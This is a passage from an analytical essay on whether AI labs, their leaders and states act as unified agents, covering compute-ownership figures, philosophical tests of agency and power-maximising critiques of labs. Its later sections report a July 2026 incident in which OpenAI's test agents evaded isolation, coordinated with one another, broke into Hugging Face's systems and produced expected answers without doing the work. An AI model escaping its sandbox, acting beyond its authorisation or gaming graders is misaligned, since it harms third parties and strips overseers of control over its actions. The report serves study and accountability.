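# Leaders, AI labs and governments as large-scale agents in control of AI development

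## The claim that a few large agents control AI development

A small number of companies, usually called AI labs, make the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of these companies are in a small number of states. According to a common account of AI development, a handful of people, the chief executives of the labs and the heads of the states, decide the technology's course, and each of them acts through an organisation of thousands as if leader and organisation were one big agent. An agent is something that has goals and a picture of its situation, and acts on that picture to serve those goals. A person is clearly an agent. It is less obvious that a company or a state can be one, or that a leader and a company can form one together. A "large-scale agent" is any agent of that size.

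### Who holds the models, the chips and the computing capacity

Much of the account's appeal comes from simple counts. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Ranking models by the computation used to train them gives nearly the same names. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that the seven models with the highest estimates all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence from that list means little, because about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

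Computing capacity, or compute, is the stock of specialised chips that a lab needs to train its models and run them for users. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs at the end of 2025. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which assumes, without firm figures, that the labs inside Google and Meta run mostly on their parent companies' chips.

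| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

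The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have led. The figures are also a year old, and the industry grows several-fold a year. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Even fewer companies own most of the chips, and they are mostly not the best-known labs. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, though that excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Chip supply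 is more concentrated than ownership. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and say the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026. The United States hosted by far the most, and China hosted three. These sites account for only about 27% of the world's AI compute, so the count is a poor guide to where the rest is located. A company's nationality doesn't settle the question either, because American firms often build abroad.

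Other figures are evidence against the claim. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38% of Epoch AI's reference figure of 16 million for chips in operation. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and models for fields such as biology and robotics. Developers such as DeepSeek in China also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Epoch AI judges these to be not far behind in quality. The labs' share of the whole economy is smaller still. *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world output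 and no country earns more than a quarter.

The trend favours the largest labs for now. In a rough illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would hold two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. Nobody knows whether the money for that exists. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats the structure of the market as unsettled and sketches four outcomes, which depend on how much capital a newcomer needs and whether companies' models are interchangeable. If entry is expensive, very large companies dominate the market whether or not their models are interchangeable. If entry becomes cheap and models become interchangeable, many firms catch up, and a few agents no longer control AI development.

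Even the most reliable of these numbers are for whole organisations, so they do not show who makes decisions inside Google or OpenAI. They can also mislead about who controls a given machine. For example, SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the users include Anthropic, which competes directly with SpaceXAI, and the smaller firms Cursor and Reflection.

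### Sam Altman's worry

Some of the people said to control AI development take the claim seriously themselves. On August 23, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," Altman said. He also feared that AI might escape human control, and suggested that this fear could itself help concentrate power, because people who are frightened enough feel a need to protect the world and will give up a great deal of liberty for safety. Wheatley took the remark as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued for stronger government regulation. A month later, in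 a dispute over whether the largest labs should slow down, critics of a slowdown made a related argument. They told NPR that it could consolidate the leading labs' position just as others were trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026).

Altman has a stake in this debate. OpenAI probably had more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, it keeps its strongest models closed, and a warning against trading liberty for safety is also an argument against rules that would bind OpenAI. Altman's position has also changed. In an earlier interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman recalled once worrying "much more" about the concentration of power, and expected AI to increase the abilities of a great many people instead. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*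 presented the August interview as a case against government regulation. Three weeks later, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reported that Altman welcomed a federal safety framework and named two things that could derail AI progress. One was concentrated power, and the other was losing control of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The statement is therefore good evidence that a leading participant considers control by a few a real possibility, but weak evidence that it will happen.

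The claim also leaves open who the few would be. In the Carlson interview, Altman spoke of "one or a handful of people or companies", and it matters a great deal whether those in control are people or companies.

### Three different claims

An extended agent is a person together with the people, institutions and machines that reliably carry out that person's intentions. Someone who says that a person controls AI through a company is claiming that the person and the company form such an agent. If Altman and OpenAI did, Altman would act through OpenAI's staff and rented data centres, and someone who knew his aims could predict what OpenAI would do.

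Anyone who says that the company itself controls AI is claiming that it is a group agent, an organisation that is an agent in its own right and not only through its members. Such a company would have goals that survive a change of chief executive and might differ from what any one employee wants.

The claim that a state is a group agent needs different evidence from the claim that a lab is one. A government contains courts, ministries and a legislature that often have legal duties to check one another, and no lab has anything quite like that. A lab could therefore qualify as a group agent when the government that regulates it does not, or the reverse.

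A lab can act like an agent even when its leader and its government do not. Suppose a lab's chief executive wants to sell a new model to a foreign customer. The company's safety board applies its written release standard and refuses, as it has refused similar sales before. The trade ministry has licensed the sale, but the defence ministry has forbidden it. The company acts like an agent with a stable goal. The chief executive does not look like an extended agent, because the organisation will not carry out the chief executive's intention, and the state does not look like a group agent, because its ministries have made contradictory decisions about the same sale. If the safety board instead gave way whenever the chief executive pressed it, the chief executive would look much more like an extended agent, and the written standard would be a poor guide to what the company would do next.

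The difference also shows in whom the staff work for. A principal is the party for whom someone else acts, as a client is the principal of a lawyer. Lawyers and economists call the one who acts an "agent", but "delegate" avoids confusion with the other sense of "agent" used here. A lab's engineers are delegates. If the leader is an extended agent, their principal is in effect the chief executive. If the company is a group agent, their principal is the company, and the chief executive is also a delegate, though a more senior one. As long as the leader and the company want the same thing, outsiders have little evidence of which one the staff work for. Conflicts between the two are the most informative cases, but they are rare and seldom public.

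### Power to and power over

"Control" in the original claim also covers two kinds of power. "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, and "power over" is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Stead and Hobbs combine the two in a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". This suits their purpose of describing extreme cases in which a few actors disempower most people. It helps to distinguish the two when judging a particular lab or leader, because an actor can have a lot of one and little of the other.

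Anthropic, for example, has more than a million H100-equivalents, which give it the power to train and run models that few others can match. But it rents nearly all of them. Its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, could in principle use that dependence to get concessions, which would be power over Anthropic. How much of this power they have depends on the contracts and on how easily Anthropic could go elsewhere, and Anthropic has been adding suppliers. The capacity figures are mostly evidence of the power to do things, and they do not measure power over others.

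Leaders similarly depend on others inside their own organisations. The chief executive of a vast enterprise may still need the cooperation of its board and senior executives. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have likewise depended on military commanders, intelligence services and senior officials, and think AI could weaken this dependence. 80,000 Hours thinks so too, and forecasts that power will become concentrated in a few organisations and then, as AI replaces employees, in a few people within them.

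### Why the description matters

The choice between these descriptions affects how a legislator might stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model. If the lab is an extension of its chief executive, persuading or replacing that person would change what the lab does, and the useful restraints are personal ones, such as individual liability or a board with real power of dismissal. If the lab is a group agent, replacing the chief executive may change little, and the legislator would do better to work on the company's charter, its release rules and the fines it faces as a company. The difference also matters in diplomacy. A promise from a head of state who personally commands the government may last only as long as that person does, whereas a state that acts as a group agent can bind the next government.

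Someone who treats every lab as an extension of its founder will blame founders for decisions they opposed but failed to stop, while someone who speaks only of "the company" may excuse an individual who gave the order. The original claim also leaves out the possibility that competition would have pushed any leader of any lab into much the same choice. In that case, persuading or replacing one leader would achieve little, and only a rule that binds all the competitors would help.

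Judging a claim that some large agent controls AI development requires a test for what counts as an agent, and then a decision about where the supposed agent ends, including whether contractors, investors, rented data centres and AI systems are part of it. One can then check whether everything inside that boundary acts as a single agent, and who makes the decisions there. The next steps are to compare the agent's power with that of other labs and of governments, and to consider what changes as AI takes over work for which leaders used to need people. The last step is to compare the result with explanations that need no such agent, especially competition.

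## Choosing a test for what counts as an agent

Nobody can observe a company's goals directly, so anyone who calls an AI lab an agent needs indirect evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked at whether treating something as an agent successfully predicts its behaviour. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit look for certain working parts inside the organisation. A group of computer scientists, most of them at the AI lab DeepMind, looks at whether behaviour changes when its consequences change.

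### Three tests of agency

Dennett called his method the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what it would sensibly do given them, and compares the result with what it does. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) quotes Dennett's criterion, which covers anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". People meet this criterion, but volcanoes and the solar system don't, because physical laws predict them better. The test has the advantage of working from outside, so a rival government can apply it to a lab without seeing any internal documents.

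For Dennett, anything predictable in this way is an agent, which seems to make agency depend on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. The definition of an agent used so far is a simpler version of this one. Its advantage is that it shows an investigator what to look for inside an organisation.

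*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

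In the paper's worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right, but so will a clockwork mouse that always rolls right, so watching them is not enough to tell them apart. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this, only the mouse that wants cheese will switch sides.

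### One lab under all three tests

Suppose a lab estimates, for each new model, the probability *p* that a release will cause serious harm and bring a penalty. Releasing at once is worth $200 million more to the lab than holding the model back, and the penalty is $1 billion. If the lab cares only about money, it should release when *p* × $1 billion is less than $200 million, which means when *p* is below 20%. If the government raises the penalty to $4 billion, the threshold falls to 5%.

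Before the change, the lab released models with estimated risks of 3%, 12% and 18% and held back one at 30%. Afterwards it released models at 2% and 4% and held back two, at 9% and 15%. An observer who took the intentional stance, treating the risk estimates as the lab's beliefs and money as its desire, could have predicted all eight decisions. One who thought the lab followed a fixed rule of releasing anything below 20% would have been wrong about the models at 9% and 15%. The second observer could have revised the rule to 5% afterwards, but only the first, who ascribed a goal to the lab, could have worked out the new figure in advance.

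To apply List and Pettit's conditions, an investigator has to look inside the lab. The risk reports could be states that represent the world, and a revenue target or a policy adopted by the board could be a state that motivates. The investigator would then have to find out whether these affect what the lab does. List counts an intention as the cause of an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would also have happened in similar circumstances with it. A similar test for the reports is whether the lab would have released the 9% model if the report had put its risk at 3%. If staff wrote the reports after the decisions, to justify them, it would not have. The lab would then fail this test, or at least the reports would not be its beliefs, even though the outside observer's predictions were all correct. Perhaps the chief executive did the calculations alone, in which case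 the agent was the chief executive and not the lab.

Kenton and colleagues would first look at whether the lab changed its policy when the penalty changed. It did, as an agent that cares about money would. They would also check whether the lab responded for the sake of the consequences. If the government charged the $4 billion every year, whatever the lab released, holding models back would no longer save any money, so a lab that had been cautious to avoid the penalty should stop being cautious. If it stayed just as cautious, something else would explain its caution.

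A further check separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese, so it would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese. Similarly, an investigator could ask what the lab does when its models become more dangerous but it faces no penalty for harm. If it still responds by holding back more models, it cares about harm itself; otherwise, it had been avoiding harm only to avoid the penalty.

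Nobody can run these experiments properly on a real lab. They require changing one thing while holding everything else fixed, but governments tend to raise penalties after an accident, when customers and staff are also frightened. Comparing two similar labs, only one of which faces the higher penalty, would give better evidence than comparing one lab before and after the increase.

The result of the test also depends on what one counts as part of the system. A thermostat alone fails the test of Kenton and colleagues, because if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching it as before. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change. A lab's written release standard is like the thermostat in that it stays the same until somebody rewrites it. The lab adapts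 when its board revises the standard, so an observer who watched only the standard for the first few months after the penalty rose might conclude that the lab had no goals.

If two agents have identical goals, the same method assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues show this with a robot that helps a person and has only that person's goals. This is a problem for judging leaders, because a chief executive and a board who both wanted only profit would look like a single agent, even if neither could direct the other.

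### Goals that fit any behaviour

All three tests can go wrong in the same way, because any behaviour fits some set of goals. One can ascribe to a lab a goal that scores 1 for doing exactly what it has done and 0 for doing anything else, and the lab will have pursued that goal perfectly. The rock in the pipe will have done the same if one ascribes to it a desire to stay where it is. Nobody proposes such goals openly, but vague goals such as "influence" or "success" can work in much the same way when the person using them decides what they mean only after seeing what the lab did.

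An ascription therefore has content only if it rules something out. The table lists the predictions of four descriptions of the invented lab, assuming the lab loses nothing from harm except the penalty.

| Description of the lab | Penalty rises from $1 billion to $4 billion | Penalty becomes a fixed yearly charge | No penalty, but models become more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants money | Holds back more models | Releases everything | Releases everything |
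| It wants to avoid harm for its own sake | No change | No change | Holds back more models |
| It follows a fixed checklist that ignores risk | No change | No change | No change |
| It wants whatever it turns out to do | Anything | Anything | Anything |

The first column alone cannot show that the lab is indifferent to harm, because a lab that wanted both money and safety might also respond to the penalty. The last column would help settle whether the lab is indifferent.

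It is reasonable to call something an agent only if doing so explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. Even precise predictions don't justify the label if a simpler description makes the same ones. List considers a chess computer, which can be described as choosing the move it thinks best or as a machine that maps each position to the next. The mechanical description does equally well, so List would not ascribe choice to the computer, or to the thermostat for the same reason.

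Laurent Orseau and colleagues propose a related test, which measures how much shorter a description of a system's behaviour becomes if we assume the system has a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this works badly when there are few possible actions, since the description of a single yes-or-no decision is already about as short as it can be. The test also relies only on what the system has done, so it can wrongly classify the rock as an agent. Both objections are serious for labs, because release decisions are few and mostly yes-or-no.

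The most useful way to judge whether a lab or government is an agent is to define "agent" by List and Pettit's conditions, start with how well outsiders can predict its behavior, and then look for cases in which the consequences of its actions changed. Those cases deserve the most weight because it is much easier to invent a good story about goals after the event than before it.

### Objections to calling an organisation an agent

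Many social scientists hold that only people have aims, a view known as methodological individualism. On this view, "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" is shorthand for the intentions of managers, directors or shareholders. List replies that social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, and that if an explanation requires some property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. Physicists accept gravity on similar grounds. The argument covers only organised groups. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not form an agent, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but whose goals remain their own. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, provided that its overall behaviour requires a goal to explain it.

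An individualist can accept all that and still doubt the starting point, because a sufficiently detailed account of the managers might explain everything. List's best answer is that a group's position on a question need not match what most of its members think, and in extreme cases no member shares it. This result is related to the "discursive dilemma", in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another. But it shows only that the connection between members and group can be complicated. Whether explaining a lab's behaviour requires attributing a goal to the lab itself still has to be settled for each lab.

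List also repeats Pettit's example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Treating the company as responsible would have closed that gap. The example is a strong argument for blaming companies but weaker evidence that this company was an agent, because an organisation in which nobody keeps track of whether the ship is safe has a poor picture of its situation, at least on that subject.

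In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave individualism a sharper form by describing the firm as a set of contracts among individuals, with no aims of its own. On this view, a lab no more wants things than the wheat market does. List relies on the practice of social scientists to argue otherwise, and cites the economic theory of the profit-maximising firm as an example. But if economists disagree about whether firms have aims, their practice cannot settle the question.

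A lab's behavior can be described in terms of both contracts and goals, just as a person's vote can be explained by firing neurons and by a wish for lower taxes. But the two descriptions can predict different things. Suppose no committee in the invented lab ever discussed the higher penalty, but insurers raised premiums for risky releases and engineers whose contracts made them liable refused to sign off. Releases would become more cautious without anyone deciding that they should, and a division with a different insurer and older contracts would carry on as before. If that division also became more cautious, a goal of the lab would be the better explanation.

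In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue against the idea that agency is a property of a single system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in social situations, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the legal setting. On this view, researchers should study how something comes to be treated as an agent rather than how much agency it has. Timaite and Castelle write about AI models, and they think companies have a motive to call these models agents because doing so shifts blame for harm from the developer to the machine. Calling a company an agent raises the same worry, because people can then blame the company for an executive's order.

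Attributions have effects of their own. When the law lets a company own property, sign contracts and pay fines, it helps to create the kind of organisation that responds to fines. Attributions are therefore worth studying alongside behaviour, but they don't settle what the behaviour was. In the invented case, whether the lab held back the 9% model after the penalty rose is a fact about the lab, regardless of whether the public blamed the founder, the company or the model.

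The result does depend on what the observer includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference. Kenton and colleagues found a specific case of this in their own method, which labels the steps toward an agent's ultimate goal as goals themselves if the investigator leaves the ultimate goal out. An investigator who recorded a lab's accidents but not its revenue could thus conclude that the lab cared about avoiding accidents for its own sake. This is a reason for investigators to state what they measured, and those who agree on what to measure can still check each other's results.

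Some philosophers think that an agent must be conscious. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) quotes Manuel Velasquez, who holds that only conscious minds literally have beliefs and intentions, and that groups have them only "in an as-if sense". None of the three tests requires an agent to be conscious. Every observation of the invented lab would be the same whether or not the lab was conscious. List treats consciousness as a separate question because a system could have experiences without choosing anything, or choose and act without having experiences.

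Knowing whether the United States is conscious would not help anyone predict its policy on AI chips. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016) tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion, using a theory that consciousness depends on how a system integrates information. If Schwitzgebel is right, people may owe the United States some moral consideration.

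### Corporations compared with AI

If organisations can be agents, then people were living with artificial agents long before computers. Kuipers (2012) argues in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* that corporations already take part in society as intelligent agents. List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI whose "hardware" is made of people. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) notes that others have made the comparison several times, but calls corporations hybrid agents because they are human organisations.

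Ted Chiang, Charles Stross, Richard Danzig and David Runciman have written about versions of the comparison. The most worrying version likens companies to misaligned AI, which pursues a goal its makers did not intend. According to this argument, a company that must increase its profits will do so at the expense of things its own staff and customers care about, much as a misaligned system would pursue its goal.

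How much it matters that corporations count as agents depends on the test. Kuipers uses a textbook definition under which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. A thermostat meets that definition, so the fact that corporations also meet it is little evidence that they share a danger with AI. Many companies would also meet the stricter conditions, as the price-setting firm in Kenton and colleagues illustrates. But to resemble misaligned AI, a company must also have a particular goal. A company that gave up profit to keep a promise would still be an agent but would have a different goal, so knowing that a lab is a corporation isn't enough to tell which kind of company it is.

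Some versions of the comparison replace the AI with a class of people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, retells a television story in which a superintelligent yoghurt gradually takes over the United States government, and interprets the yoghurt as the economic and political elite that AI will bring to power. The story is a useful reminder that people can abuse control of AI. But the claim that an elite is an agent is much weaker than the claim about companies, because an elite has no board or shared accounts. Unless its members organise, it is more like the pedestrians than a firm.

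Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, has objected that corporations are far weaker than a superintelligence would be. He is right, because people do most of a company's thinking, at human speed, and must be willing to carry out its decisions. The fact that society has survived large companies is therefore poor evidence that it would survive a hostile superintelligence. But the objection doesn't show that companies aren't agents, since none of the tests measures strength and the mouse passes one of them. A company can be an agent with the wrong goal and still be much less dangerous than a machine with the same goal, though the difference may shrink as companies hand more of their thinking to AI.

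### The claim that labs maximise power

Some critics apply this kind of reasoning to the AI labs themselves. They model a lab as fundamentally a power-maximising entity with a layer of safety habits on top. On this model the habits are real, in that safety researchers do sincere work, the lab publishes commitments, and its leaders may fully believe in them. But whenever safety seriously conflicts with the lab's power or its ability to build more capable models, the lab weakens or drops the commitment, and staff who can't accept the justification leave. The power-seeking isn't located in any one department, and nobody needs to intend it. These critics are treating the lab as a group agent in the full sense, since the goal they ascribe to it may belong to none of its members.

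As evidence, the critics point out that OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, the computing capacity it had promised. They add that safety staff have left OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Anthropic has changed its own safety commitments. These cases fit the model, but several also fit more ordinary explanations. Staff turnover is high across the industry. An organisation with several goals and a limited budget will often disappoint the people responsible for one of them. A lab may also mind delaying a release far more than losing a small share of its computing capacity, in which case it would fund a good deal of safety research but resist safety reviews that took months.

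Careless defenders of the model can explain almost anything a lab does as seeking power. If a lab pays for safety research, they can say that the research was cheap or, if it was expensive, that it was good publicity or improved the product. If a lab gives up revenue to keep a restriction on its AI models, they can say that it was asserting its independence and so increasing its power in the long run. Used in this way, "power" is equivalent to a goal that gives a score of 1 to whatever the lab did, so it fits any behavior.

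Power also takes forms that cannot always be ranked against each other. Suppose a lab must choose between accepting a military contract, which would give it influence over a government, and refusing it, which would help it recruit the best researchers. The aim of maximising power does not determine the choice. If the lab's leaders then decide on grounds of safety, their values have affected the outcome, even if the model is otherwise right.

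A defender can avoid this by saying in advance what would count against the model. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards on the military use of its AI models, for example, a defender could have used the model to predict at the start that Anthropic would eventually concede. The defender could also have said that the model would lose credibility if Anthropic kept the safeguards, lost the work at great cost and remained a leading lab. Because the prediction also has to cover later, quieter concessions, it needs a date by which the defender will admit to having been wrong.

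The strongest evidence would come from cases where pursuing safety and pursuing power would lead a lab to act differently, as in the last column of the table. A lab that only maximises power should still release a model on the planned date after learning that it is more dangerous than expected, if regulators and customers will never find out. Outsiders rarely hear of such cases, almost by definition. Internal records, testimony from former staff, and inspectors with access to both could reveal some of them.

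Even a long series of abandoned commitments could have another explanation. Labs that give up too much for safety may run out of money or fall behind, leaving at the front only those that happened to put growth first. The survivors would then look as if they were maximising power, even though no lab had ever adapted its policy to that end, just as a rock may fit a pipe only because it is the one that didn't wash through.

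## Drawing the boundary around a leader, a lab or a state

Whether a thermostat passes Kenton and colleagues' test depends on whether its designers count as part of it. Organisations raise the same difficulty. "OpenAI" could mean its chief executive, its staff, or its staff plus its investors, rented data centres and AI models, and these may appear to have different goals.

Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers have worked out at least four ways to draw the boundary around a leader, a lab or a state. These methods lead to different conclusions about an event in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers against OpenAI's wishes.

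### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on computers, and gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. As OpenAI recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's.

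Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

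The trouble began with tasks that seemed unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they believed that OpenAI's automatic grader would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. The grader did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

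Many agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but might still lead to a solution. At least one refused, as an excerpt from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong shows. METR relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts and warns that those models were often unreliable, so its account of why particular agents acted is less certain than its account of what they did.

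### Hobbes on who owns an act

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished the "actor", who speaks or acts for others, from the "author", who has authorised the actor and therefore owns what the actor does. He argued that a crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for everyone in it. Its members can still disagree, because the unity lies in the representative. In Hobbes's account, subjects form a state this way by authorising a sovereign, and they then own everything the sovereign does, including acts they hate.

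This explains how a state or a company can make a promise. When a chief executive signs a contract, the company has signed it, even if most of the staff never hear of it. But people can own an act without helping to carry it out. Hobbes himself allowed that a frightened soldier may run from a battle the sovereign has ordered, so knowing whom a leader represents is a poor guide to what those people will do.

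Hobbes also allowed for limited authority. People who limit what their representative may do own only the acts within those limits, and a company's representative who goes beyond the company's charter acts alone. OpenAI gave its agents limited authority. The models "were told to hack" but not "to break into another company's servers", according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. On Hobbes's account, the break-in was therefore not OpenAI's act.

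Someone else should then own the break-in, and the only candidates are the AI agents. Hobbes thought that bridges, idols and people without the use of reason could not be authors. If AI agents can't be authors either, nobody owns the break-in. Hobbes's account works well only for a representative who can answer for exceeding a commission.

### From Otto's notebook to a staff

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered the smaller boundary around a single mind. They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people believe things they haven't yet called to mind. They counted the notebook as part of his mind because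 he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds in it and endorsed each entry when he wrote it.

They thought that another person could sometimes play the notebook's role, given enough trust, reliance and access. A president who consults the same advisers before every decision and trusts their briefings comes close. But an adviser chooses what goes into a briefing and may slant it to protect a budget or a friend. The president has endorsed the adviser rather than each statement, and usually can't check them all. An adviser can also resign, so the arrangement lasts only while the adviser has a reason to stay, such as pay, conviction or fear.

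A staff also takes actions, unlike Otto's notebook, which only stored information. A leader and a staff form an extended agent only if the staff does what the leader would want when the leader isn't watching, even when its members dislike an instruction or no instruction covers the situation.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two critics of the extended mind, object that a close connection to a mind doesn't make something part of it. The objection is stronger for a staff than for a notebook, because an adviser already has a mind, and cooperation between two people explains most of what the adviser contributes. Describing staff as part of the leader's mind is worthwhile only when they follow the leader so closely that their own aims no longer help to predict what they do.

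OpenAI's agents in July fell well short of that. They were constantly available, but OpenAI was still testing them to find out what they could do. A model would be a much better candidate if engineers used its work without reading it.

### How an actor grows and shrinks

In *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (1981), the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour began from Hobbes but asked how the sovereign became so large. They answered that an actor grows by putting other people's work into "black boxes", arrangements so routine that nobody needs to think about what is inside them. A chief executive who announces a release for Tuesday relies on engineers, contracts, payroll software and power stations, and is large to the extent that all of these can go unmentioned. Walls, uniforms and written agreements hold human relationships in place even when nobody is attending to them, whereas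 baboons have to keep renewing their alliances in person.

Black boxes can be reopened. In the early 1970s the French electricity company EDF planned a future of electric cars in which the carmaker Renault would do little more than build the bodies. Renault's engineers attacked the plan's assumptions about batteries, fuel cells and customers, and the plan failed. Within a few years EDF, which had seemed able to speak for a whole industry, no longer could.

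OpenAI shrank in the same sense in July. While the agents kept to their tasks, a few people could launch tens of thousands of them and work on other things. After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of others. In Callon and Latour's terms, the agents' work helped make OpenAI large only as long as they cooperated.

An advantage of their approach is that the boundary can move. But people often learn that they were wrong to treat an organization as a black box only after a serious failure, so an investigator has to look for earlier signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related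 security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

Routine cooperation also reaches too far. Every lab takes its electricity supply for granted, and the power company doesn't thereby share the lab's goals.

### Authority and employment in law

Lawyers often have to decide whose act something was. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a standard American text under which the principal and the delegate must both agree to the relationship, and the delegate is subject to the principal's control. Anything the delegate does within the authority the principal has given counts as the principal's act. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their duties, even wrongs the employer has forbidden.

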